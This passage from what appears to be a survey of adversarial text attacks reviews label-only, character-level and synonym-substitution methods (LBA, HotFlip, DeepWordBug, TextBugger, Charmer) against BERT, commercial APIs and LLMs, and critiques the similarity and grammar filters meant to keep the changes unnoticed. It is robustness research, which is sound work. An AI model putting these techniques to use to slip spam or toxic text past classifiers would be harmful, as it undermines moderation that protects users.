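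Human evaluations of these attacks mostly cover validity, meaning and grammar. In those for TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the genetic attack, readers were not asked whether they suspected that a computer had altered the text. Garg and Ramakrishnan came closer when they tested their attack, BAE. They showed three annotators 50 genuine texts, then asked them to rate others for grammar and for how likely they were to belong to the same collection. On one dataset, originals scored 4.26 out of 5, BAE's replacements 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17, so the annotators did notice a difference. Larger surveys by independent researchers have studied this more thoroughly.

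Jin and colleagues give examples of TextFooler's mistakes. In a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify". In another sentence, it changed "is biking" to "is motorcycle". The part-of-speech check allowed this because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. They also warn that replacing "kid" with "girl" does no harm in a film review, but changes the correct answer when the question is whether "a girl is running" follows from "a kid is running".

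### Attacks without confidence figures

Many commercial services return only a label, without confidence scores. The ranking step then fails because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the attacker usually can't tell which words matter most. *Hard-label* attacks are designed for this situation. They first alter the text heavily until the label changes, then restore as much of the original as they can while keeping the new label.

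*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack whose design later attacks followed. It replaces the words at a randomly chosen 30% of positions with random synonyms, one at a time, until the model gives a wrong label. It then tries restoring each original word, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original text, as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic algorithm improves the result further.

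A recent example is LBA, by Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*. It uses the same random start but repairs the text differently. At each step it picks one of the already altered positions at random and proposes another synonym for it. Before spending a query, it computes a score for the proposed text $x'$:

$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x)$$

$A$ estimates how likely the change is to keep the label wrong. LBA calculates it from a running count of how often changes at that position have appeared in successful texts, which it uses in place of the missing confidence figures. $Q$ is the quality of the text compared with the original $x$. If the new score compares well with the score of the current text $x^*$, LBA probably accepts the proposal and submits it to the model. It sometimes accepts a worse one too, which keeps it from getting stuck, and it may return to any altered position later.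 This way of sampling, which compares scores at each step, comes from Metropolis-Hastings, a standard statistical method.

Guo and colleagues define high quality as similarity plus fluency, and measure it with four terms:

$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,P$$

$S$ is the sentence encoder's cosine similarity between the new text and the original. $C$ rises as the number of altered words falls below that of the ruined starting version. $G$ is 1 if a grammar checker finds no more errors in the new text than in the current one, and 0 otherwise. $P$ compares the new text's perplexity with that of the original and the ruined version. As printed, $P$ grows when perplexity gets worse, which would reward unnatural wording and is presumably a mistake. The weights came from trial runs, and half of the total depends on how few words differ.

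The experiments strictly limited the number of queries, to as few as 50 for short film reviews. With that limit, label-only attacks fooled a BERT classifier on 90.7% of the reviews, while TextFooler, which had access to the classifier's confidence scores, fooled it on 13.7%. Ranking every word and testing candidates uses up 50 queries quickly, whereas random changes usually work almost immediately. All the label-only attacks in the comparison, including LBA, used the same random start and therefore had the same success rate. LBA was better at repairing the text afterwards, leaving 14.0% of the words altered, against 21.6% for the next best attack. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, the figures were 8.2% and 17.2%.

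Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models instructed to classify texts. The success rates on short film reviews were 89.6% for LLaMA 2, 96.6% for Vicuna and 71.7% for a small version of GPT-4o. On Yelp reviews they were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%, respectively. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer tests cover more recent models.

LBA's texts scored best among the label-only attacks on all the quality measures, but the scores are modest. Ten volunteers labelled altered versions of 50 short film reviews and agreed with the original label 70.4% of the time. Agreement was 90.6% for the longer IMDB reviews. GPT-4o, used as an additional judge, rated 38% of the altered short reviews and 15.5% of the altered news articles as texts it could "fully understand".

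One of the paper's examples is a restaurant review that calls the service "almost always top notch and prompt". LBA replaced "prompt" with "expeditious" and "notch" with "buttocks", and LLaMA 2 changed its classification from positive to negative. Guo and colleagues present the result as more similar to the original and more fluent than those of rival attacks, some of which altered a large part of the review. It does score better by their formula, which counts the nonsensical "top buttocks" as a single changed word in a long text.

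## Attack experiments that swap, drop or insert characters

Almost any misspelling works in a character-level attack, so the attacker doesn't need a list of plausible substitutes. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, but a text classifier's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. A random edit therefore nearly always turns a word into a string the classifier doesn't know.

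### What a misspelling does to a model's input

Gao and colleagues trained a word-based spam filter on emails from the energy company Enron. One message, which began "breaking news" and promised to "save thousands", received a spam score of 1.00. When they swapped two letters in each of two words, giving "breaking nwes" and "save thuosands", the score fell to 0.14. The filter replaces both misspellings with the same placeholder for unknown words.

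The placeholder can bias the classifier towards one label. In the Enron emails, 70% of its occurrences were in spam, so misspelling words in a legitimate email tends to make the filter classify it as spam.

Most current language models instead cut an unfamiliar word into pieces, called subwords. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), for example, "young" is a single piece, but "youneg" becomes two. BERT's tokeniser, the program that cuts up the words, looks for the longest piece that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows how this goes wrong with "natuee", a misspelling of "nature". In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), the error does little harm because it comes at the end of the word and leaves the stem whole.

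| Word | Misspelling | Edit | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| news | nwes | swap | the placeholder for unknown words |
| young | youneg | insertion | "you", "neg" |
| nature | natuee | replacement | "nat", "ue", "e" |
| robustness | robustnesss | insertion | "robust", "ness", "s" |

Some misspellings are common enough that a tokeniser stores them whole. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser built from web pages is more likely to store "teh" this way than one built from carefully edited text. They also trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. A model that read text byte by byte, which in English means letter by letter, was substantially more robust to altered text than the standard subword models, as was one with an unusual tokeniser that looks ahead before deciding where to cut. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024)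 reports that larger language models cope better with misspellings but still make errors because of them. Training a model on varied ways of cutting the same word also helps.

Models that read letters are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier that builds each word's vector from its letters, so that no word is unknown. After one edit, a word's vector was often closer to those of unrelated words than to its original vector. The nearest neighbours of "taln", an altered "talk", were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent", and those of "loral", an altered "local", included "moral" and "coral".

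### Four operations, and the choice of where to use them

DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, uses four kinds of edit.

| Original | Swap | Replace | Delete | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Taem | Texm | Tem | Tezam |
| Artist | Artsit | Arxist | Artst | Articst |
| Computer | Comptuer | Computnr | Compter | Comnputer |

A swap counts as two edits, and each of the other operations counts as one. The choice of operation makes little difference against a word-based model, since every misspelling becomes the same placeholder.

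The effect of a typo depends heavily on which word contains it. In the *Adv-BERT* experiments, a BERT classifier was 92.9% accurate on single sentences from film reviews. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy to 86.1%, and one in the most influential word lowered it to 69.0%. A typo in the least influential word lowered it only to 91.7%.

Trying every possible edit is expensive. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, count the possibilities by imagining a blank before, between and after the letters, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Putting a letter in place of a blank is an insertion, and putting a blank in place of a letter is a deletion. A text $S$ of $|S|$ characters then has $2|S|+1$ positions, and with an alphabet $\Gamma$ the number of texts within one edit is at most

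$$(|\Gamma| + 1)(2|S| + 1)$$

The film review sentences have 214 positions on average and use 55 different characters, so a single edit has about 12,000 candidates. The number of candidates grows exponentially with further edits, so every attack needs a way to avoid testing them all.

### HotFlip estimates every replacement at once

HotFlip is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can see the model's internal calculations. It uses the gradient of the loss, $J$, a number that rises as the model moves away from the correct answer. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if a given input number changed.

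In a character-based model, each character is a vector with a 1 at its own place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. For position $j$ of word $i$, the estimated change in the loss is therefore

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

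Suppose, with invented figures, that the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is −0.3 for the current "d", 0.2 for "n" and 0.8 for "P". Changing "d" to "n" should raise the loss by 0.5, and changing it to "P" by 1.1, so the attack uses "mooP". These are only estimates, because the gradient may change over the step. But one forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the effect of every replacement in the text.

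HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because all the later letters of the word shift by one place. It uses a beam search to combine several edits, keeping ten texts at each step. *White-to-Black* (2019) criticises HotFlip for needing a full search for each new text because it learns nothing from earlier ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack their character-level classifier on AG News, allowing it to change up to 10% of the characters. The attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. When the attack only had to push confidence in a wrong topic above 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about ten in a 240-character article. About 80% of its edits replaced one character with another.

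In one example, a single edit changed the label of an article about the centenary of the South African township of Soweto. The classifier had low confidence in its original label, "World" (57%), but changing "mood" to "mooP" in the phrase "a mood of optimism" switched the label to "Science/Technology" (95%).

The attack accepts an edit only if the new string is not in the vocabulary, because a real word might change the meaning, whereas readers can usually work out the intended word behind a misspelling. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers 600 articles, half of them altered, and asked for the topic. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered articles. This is good evidence that the edits preserve the topic for human readers, but the task gave workers no chance to report that an article looked odd.

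HotFlip can also replace whole words. With constraints on the meaning and grammar of the replacements, it found adversarial examples for only 2% of the film review sentences that the model had classified correctly.

### DeepWordBug works without seeing inside the model

DeepWordBug needs only the model's confidence scores. It ranks the words first and then misspells them from the top of the list. One of its scores replaces a word with the placeholder and records how far the confidence falls. Two others suit models that read from left to right:

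$$\text{Head}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{Tail}(x_i) = F(x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $F$ is the model's confidence and $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ words. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score of "favorite" compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". A fourth score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

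The attack then makes a random edit to each word in turn until it reaches a fixed edit distance, which Gao and colleagues set at 30 for their main results. They attacked a word-based neural network on eight datasets, five of which are in this table. The last column gives the share of words in an average text that 30 one-letter edits would misspell if each fell on a different word.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (tail score) | Words misspelled |
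|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41 | 90.5% | 21.3% | 74% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 54 | 98.7% | 28.5% | 55% |
| Amazon reviews, two labels | 83 | 95.5% | 42.6% | 36% |
| Yelp reviews, two labels | 130 | 95.9% | 34.5% | 23% |
| Enron emails | 190 | 96.4% | 25.8% | 16% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 68% of its original value across the eight datasets. A character-based network lost 48% when the attack used the placeholder score.

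Gao and colleagues cite the Enron figure of 16% to show that the changes are small, but a short news article with three quarters of its words misspelled is conspicuously altered. Their comparison with randomly chosen words is also puzzling, because under the same limit it left accuracy on AG News at 89.3%, a surprisingly small loss if most of the words had become unknown. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objects that enough misspellings may change the meaning irreversibly.

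One of the paper's examples supports the objection. In a legitimate email about a gas pipeline, DeepWordBug changed "texas gas system to the carthage curve" to "texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". The filter then classified the email as spam with full confidence, but a human recipient might well have thought it was spam too.

The paper also shifts its standard for success. It sets out to make words "imperceptibly different", then answers critics who call the edits perceptible by arguing that people still understand the text, which concerns meaning and validity. Its evidence comes from psychological studies of people reading words with jumbled letters.

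A simple autocorrector restored much of the lost accuracy. In a test on AG News, the attack lowered accuracy from 88.5% to about 12–15%. Correcting the text first raised accuracy to 77.3% for swaps and 82.1% for insertions, but only to 62.4% for deletions. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy after correction was 33.7%.

### TextBugger mixes misspellings with synonyms

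Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, chose their edits partly for how they would look to a reader. The attack tries five on each word:

- It inserts a space, as in "aw ful". This is meant for short words, because a long one might split into two real words.
- It deletes a letter other than the first or last, as in "clichs" for "cliches".
- It swaps two neighbouring letters, again leaving the first and last alone, as in "fooilsh".
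- It replaces a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, as in "fo0lish" with a zero.
- It replaces the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a word embedding, as in "silly" for "foolish".

When TextBugger has no access to the model's internals, it first submits each sentence separately to find those that most support the original label. It then ranks the words in these sentences by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence in that label, much as TextFooler does. To each word in turn, it applies whichever of the five edits lowers that confidence most. The attack fails if the sentence encoder's similarity score falls to 0.8 or below.

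The attacked systems included commercial services. The first four rows of this table show tests on long film reviews from IMDB, and the last row shows a test on rude comments from Wikipedia. The last column gives TextBugger's success rate after a Microsoft spelling checker corrected the altered texts.

| Service | DeepWordBug's success | TextBugger's success | Words TextBugger changed | TextBugger after correction |
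|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |

DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in these tests. Its main disadvantage was picking edits at random, whereas TextBugger tested several and kept the best. Both attacks are far less effective after spelling correction, but the spell checker fixed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's word replacements, which are correctly spelled. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weaknesses, so the figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

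A re-test of TextBugger produced much larger edits. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that the attack changed more than 59% of the words on average across tasks that included emails and tweets. In the tweets, it altered nearly 98% of the web addresses, which would break the links. *ReinforceBug* concludes that TextBugger's success rate is overestimated because many of its successes violate the constraints.

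#### What 297 readers noticed

Li and colleagues recruited 297 crowd workers to label 500 original texts and 500 altered ones, drawn from the film reviews and the Wikipedia comments. Three workers saw each text, and each worker labelled at most 20. They also marked any "suspicious words or inappropriate expression".

The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones, so the attack hardly affected how accurately they labeled the texts. Many of the texts already contained spelling and grammar mistakes. The workers found 38.0% of these mistakes and 30.1% of the alterations, from which Li and colleagues conclude that the alterations are inconspicuous.

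The 30.1% detectability figure is a rate per word, not the share of altered texts in which a reader noticed something. If a reader spots each altered word with a probability of 0.30, independently of the others, the probability of missing every alteration is $0.70^3$, or about 34%, in a review with three of them, and $0.70^{10}$, or about 3%, in a review with ten. Real readers' chances are not independent, but a low rate per word can still occur with a high rate per text.

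The average also covers different kinds of edit. Readers found inserted spaces most easily, followed by look-alike characters. Almost all the look-alikes they found were zeros in place of "o", and they seldom found a "1" in place of "l". Synonyms were the hardest to find, so the rate for misspellings alone must have been above 30.1%. The instructions also make the result harder to interpret, since an "inappropriate expression" in a rude comment could be an insult. The workers missed most of the ordinary mistakes too, which suggests that they were not proofreading closely.

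### Charmer and the belief that character attacks are easy to stop

Spelling correction worked well enough that researchers came to regard character-level attacks as easy to defend against. Danish Pruthi and colleagues contributed to this view with a spelling corrector, which they published in 2019 along with an attack of their own. So did robust encodings, a 2020 method that gives similarly spelled words the same code. Abad Rocamora and colleagues challenged this view with an attack called Charmer.

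Charmer tests every position in the text, including the imaginary blanks, by putting a space there and measuring the effect on the model. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions and tries every available character in each. It then makes the most damaging edit and starts again, so that each new edit takes account of the last. For a model that gives the correct label $y$ the score $f_y$, the quantity it tries to raise is

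$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{\hat{y} \neq y} f_{\hat{y}} - f_y$$

The attack succeeds when a wrong label scores as high as the correct one. It could make up to 10 edits in most texts and up to 20 in news articles.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT and on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. For Llama 2, they used a faster version of Charmer that keeps only one position at a time. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average edit distance in characters.

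| Attack | BERT, AG News | BERT, film review sentences | Llama 2, film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5%, 11.8 | 81.4%, 3.7 | 50.8%, 5.2 |
| TextBugger | 50.9%, 19.8 | 68.5%, 6.0 | 41.9%, 9.0 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 79.0%, 53.2 | 95.2%, 17.2 | 85.8%, 20.9 |
| Charmer | 98.5%, 3.7 | 100.0%, 1.5 | 95.5%, 2.6 |

The older character attacks look weak here because of how they searched for edits. A newer one, Charmer, made BERT misclassify every film review sentence it had classified correctly, with an average of about one and a half edits per sentence.

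The defences had succeeded partly because their designers tested them against an attacker that followed strict rules. It never changed a word's first or last letter, never edited words of fewer than four characters, never edited the same word twice and used only lowercase letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded 70.3% of the time against the spelling corrector and 0.96% of the time against robust encodings. Without them, it succeeded 100% of the time against both. Lifting only the lowercase rule, which allowed punctuation, spaces and capitals, raised its success against robust encodings to 98.09%. Allowing changes to the first letter instead raised it to 88.9%.

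Spaces inside words caused particular trouble. The spelling corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and robust encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing".

Charmer showed that character attacks can be strong, at least against models of that generation. They are easy to defend against only if the attacker keeps to ordinary typing errors, and even then, robust encodings lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 92.4% to 83.9%. Training the model on Charmer's examples worked better than correcting the text. It reduced the success rate of single-edit attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, with accuracy at 87.2%, but did not protect against synonym attacks.

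More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond English. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five BERT-type models that classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Inserting diacritics, the small marks that show vowels, reduced the accuracy of some models by 92%. Character-level noise remained a problem even after they trained the models on altered texts. They note that different vowel marks can completely change an Arabic word's meaning, so a small edit distance is weak evidence that the tweet still means the same thing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most attacks of this kind suit alphabetic languages, while Japanese typing produces its own errors, such as choosing the wrong characters when converting typed sounds.

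### What the attacks leave to the reader

All these attacks try to stay unnoticed mainly by changing few characters. According to *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), popular attacks enforce imperceptibility by limiting edit distance. TextBugger also uses its rules about first and last letters, look-alike characters and a minimum sentence similarity. Charmer uses only characters that already occur in the dataset, so that unusual symbols don't reveal the attack.

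None of these attacks checks grammar or fluency or requires the altered string to be a word, and HotFlip requires that it not be one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that perplexity would be the wrong test for such edits. GPT-2, an older language model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but "This film is goodd" 1,045. A harmless typo therefore raises perplexity far more than a word change that reverses the meaning. This is a fair point about meaning, but the high perplexity also reflects a misspelling that readers can see.

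The attacks may also produce errors that a person would never make. Charmer most often inserts punctuation and symbols, producing strings like "for$ce" for "force" and "p4art" for "part". The intended words are easy to guess, but a dollar sign in the middle of "force" does not look much like a typing mistake.

An attack that relies on readers to correct the altered word works only if the change looks like a mistake. Charmer changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits", which most people could still correct. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues deleted a letter from the same sentence and produced "Everyone really lies the newest benefits". In a news article, Charmer inserted a letter into "AP" (Associated Press) and made it "AFP", which is a different news agency, so a reader would have no reason to correct it.

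## Tests of whether the substitutes are synonyms and the filters work

Since 2020, several studies have examined the altered texts and individual swaps much more closely than the attacks' designers did. They found that most of the replacement words are not synonyms in context, and that the filters let them through.

### Readers' ratings of altered reviews

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on long film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and single sentences from film reviews. They also ran the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues against an older neural network on IMDB. For each attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful examples at random and collected answers from ten crowd workers on each.

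The workers saw both versions side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. They rated the claim that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

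TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another review, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier's output changed from negative to positive, which is arguably the right label for the new wording.

They checked grammar by running both versions of each text through LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, it found "a" or "an" before a plural 294 times, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 times in the originals. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of medical language models, misreports the 38% as the share of altered texts whose meaning changed.

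The suspicion test used only sentences from film reviews, because longer texts took too long to judge. Workers marked original and TextFooler sentences as real or computer-altered, and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 57% of the altered sentences and took the other 43% for real. They also wrongly marked 19% of the originals as altered.

### A stricter TextFooler

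Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but has stricter filters, with thresholds based on people's answers. Workers first judged whether one word could replace another without changing a sentence's meaning, which led to a minimum word similarity of 0.9. (TextFooler's paper gives 0.7, but the version Morris and colleagues describe used 0.5.) Workers then rated 100 texts at each of several levels of sentence similarity, and the average rating reached "agree" at 0.98. TFAdjusted also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

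The table gives success rates against BERT, including those for versions of TFAdjusted with one filter removed.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

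Among texts that passed the filters, ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and workers could tell altered sentences from real ones only 58.8% of the time.

The word threshold blocked the most attacks. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference, so either the other filters already excluded most ungrammatical words or the checker missed them.

A comparison using the same software showed that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. With TextFooler's constraints, its greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of film review sentences and the genetic search on 95.0%. With TFAdjusted's constraints, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. However, the genetic search needed thousands of queries per sentence, while the greedy search needed fewer than 100.

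### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022, revised 2023) studied the swaps in a public collection of altered news articles that had fooled a BERT classifier trained on AG News.

PWWS takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but it uses the synonyms for every sense without checking which one the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". The PWWS candidates also include "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms for "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something.

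Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each word that PWWS had replaced. Of 26,600 replacements in 4,140 articles, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the original word, such as a different tense. In a headline about a company, "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". In a report on a poisoned politician, a scientist who had analysed his blood instead "analyzed his lineage".

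Attacks that use word embeddings or BERT have a different problem, because few of the candidates from these sources are synonyms in any sense. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each source. The counter-fitted embeddings supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. BERT supplied 0.14 and 0.58 when the original word was left in its input, and 0.08 and 0.36 when the word was masked. For "private", in an article about a privately funded space launch, the candidates from the embeddings included "clandestine" and "soldier", and those from BERT with the word masked included "google" and "facebook".

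These counts look worse than they are. Zang and colleagues had found that WordNet offers only three to four substitutes per word on average, so a list of 30 could not contain many more synonyms than that. The embeddings still retrieved only about a third of the possible synonyms, and most of those matched the wrong sense of the word.

A poor candidate list would do little harm if the filters removed the bad words. This table shows the words that ended up in the altered articles. (Its figures for PWWS come from an appendix and differ slightly from those in the paper's main text.)

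| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| TFAdjusted | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Synonyms of the original word, in any of its senses, make up 4.1% of TextFooler's final replacements. They make up the same share of the unfiltered candidates from the embeddings, an average of 1.23 words in each list of 30. TextFooler's filters may have raised the share while its preference for words that damage the classifier's prediction lowered it, but together they did not increase it.

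### Why each filter fails

Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on word similarity separates synonyms with the right sense from each kind of bad replacement. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of accepted words that are valid with the share of valid words that are accepted. The area is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one.

| Replacements to be rejected | Score |
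|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The threshold reliably removes antonyms and random words, but it is little better than chance at removing wrong-sense synonyms. Each word has one embedding for all its senses, so the similarity between "recommend" and "urge" is the same whatever "recommend" means in the sentence. The threshold's score for other forms of the same word is below 0.5 because they tend to be closer to the original than real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove valid substitutes before wrong inflections.

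The good result for antonyms depends on counter-fitting, and ordinary embeddings still have trouble separating antonyms from synonyms. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) built a Turkish synonym resource from 15 million words and phrases. They report that raising the similarity threshold often fails to keep opposites out of the same group, so they trained a separate classifier to distinguish the relations between words.

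**Sentence similarity.** In another test, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each article with a single kind of substitute, then measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and it made no difference whether the synonyms had the right sense. The average score was roughly 0.80 or higher even with random common words, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Several newer encoders also failed to distinguish right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, although two of them were better at recognising antonyms.

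Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, also blame training that relies on context, as the training of ordinary word embeddings does. In their example, the encoder gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty".

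More recent encoders have the same weakness with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high similarity score. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a common definition of sentence similarity is based mainly on topic and ignores negation. Under that definition, two sentences on the same topic can deserve a high score even if they contradict each other, so the score is a poor test of whether a substitution has preserved the meaning.

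Morris had reached a more favourable conclusion about the Universal Sentence Encoder after attacking it directly. The attack replaced at least three words in a sentence with antonyms while trying to keep the encoder's similarity score above a threshold. At any threshold, ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attacks. Morris took this as a sign that the encoder is an effective filter and that most adversarial examples are real errors by the classifier.

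But few short sentences contain three replaceable words with antonyms, so many of these attacks may have failed because they had too few words to replace. Chiang and Lee add that a real attack may replace words other than those with antonyms. An appendix to the study by Morris also supports the more pessimistic view. On ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, the encoder distinguished paraphrases from other pairs with a score of 0.827, where 0.5 is chance. On pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored only 0.608. In the test closest to a real attack, which used sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or antonyms, it scored 0.635.

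**Grammar.** Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verbs using rules designed to make them ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool flagged an average of only 0.97 errors per item. It did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers". It catches some errors of this type, such as "want to knew" in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, but misses most of them.

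### The disagreement over TFAdjusted

These weaknesses affect TFAdjusted the most, because its thresholds are so high that 43.2% of its replacements are other forms of the original word. In one news article, it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Chiang and Lee conclude that its texts are often ungrammatical. Yet the crowd workers had trouble telling these texts from real ones and agreed that they kept the original meaning.

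Both findings can be true. A wrong ending rarely changes what a sentence is about, so a reader can notice "marketed" and still agree that the meaning is the same. Suspicion may be low because people make such mistakes too. TFAdjusted also gave readers less to notice, since it changed 11% of the words in the film review sentences, compared with 19% for TextFooler. That is about two words instead of four in a 20-word sentence.

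The claim that TFAdjusted's texts contain no new grammar errors has little independent support. Morris and colleagues measured those errors with LanguageTool, the same program that had filtered the texts, so a score of zero was guaranteed.

Chiang and Lee did not count how many of the changed word forms were wrong, and some are correct English. TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The changed sentence still advises against the film, so the classifier made a real mistake. The 43.2% should not be read as an error rate, because it includes all changed word forms, many of which leave the correct label unchanged.

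Herel and colleagues checked TextFooler and TFAdjusted with five native or highly proficient English speakers. In a test on hateful tweets, TFAdjusted succeeded on only 2.6% of inputs, but the readers accepted nearly all of the results as similar in meaning. This supports the ratings for meaning but doesn't settle the argument about grammar, because the readers had instructions to ignore typos and "grammatical inconsistencies".

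### People judge one substitution at a time

A thesaurus check can reject acceptable synonyms, and programs that label word senses make mistakes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, avoided both problems by asking people. They took 100 single-word substitutions from each of four attacks and had ten crowd workers rate whether each replacement would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Five workers each rated another 100 per attack, shown in a short passage. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

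| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

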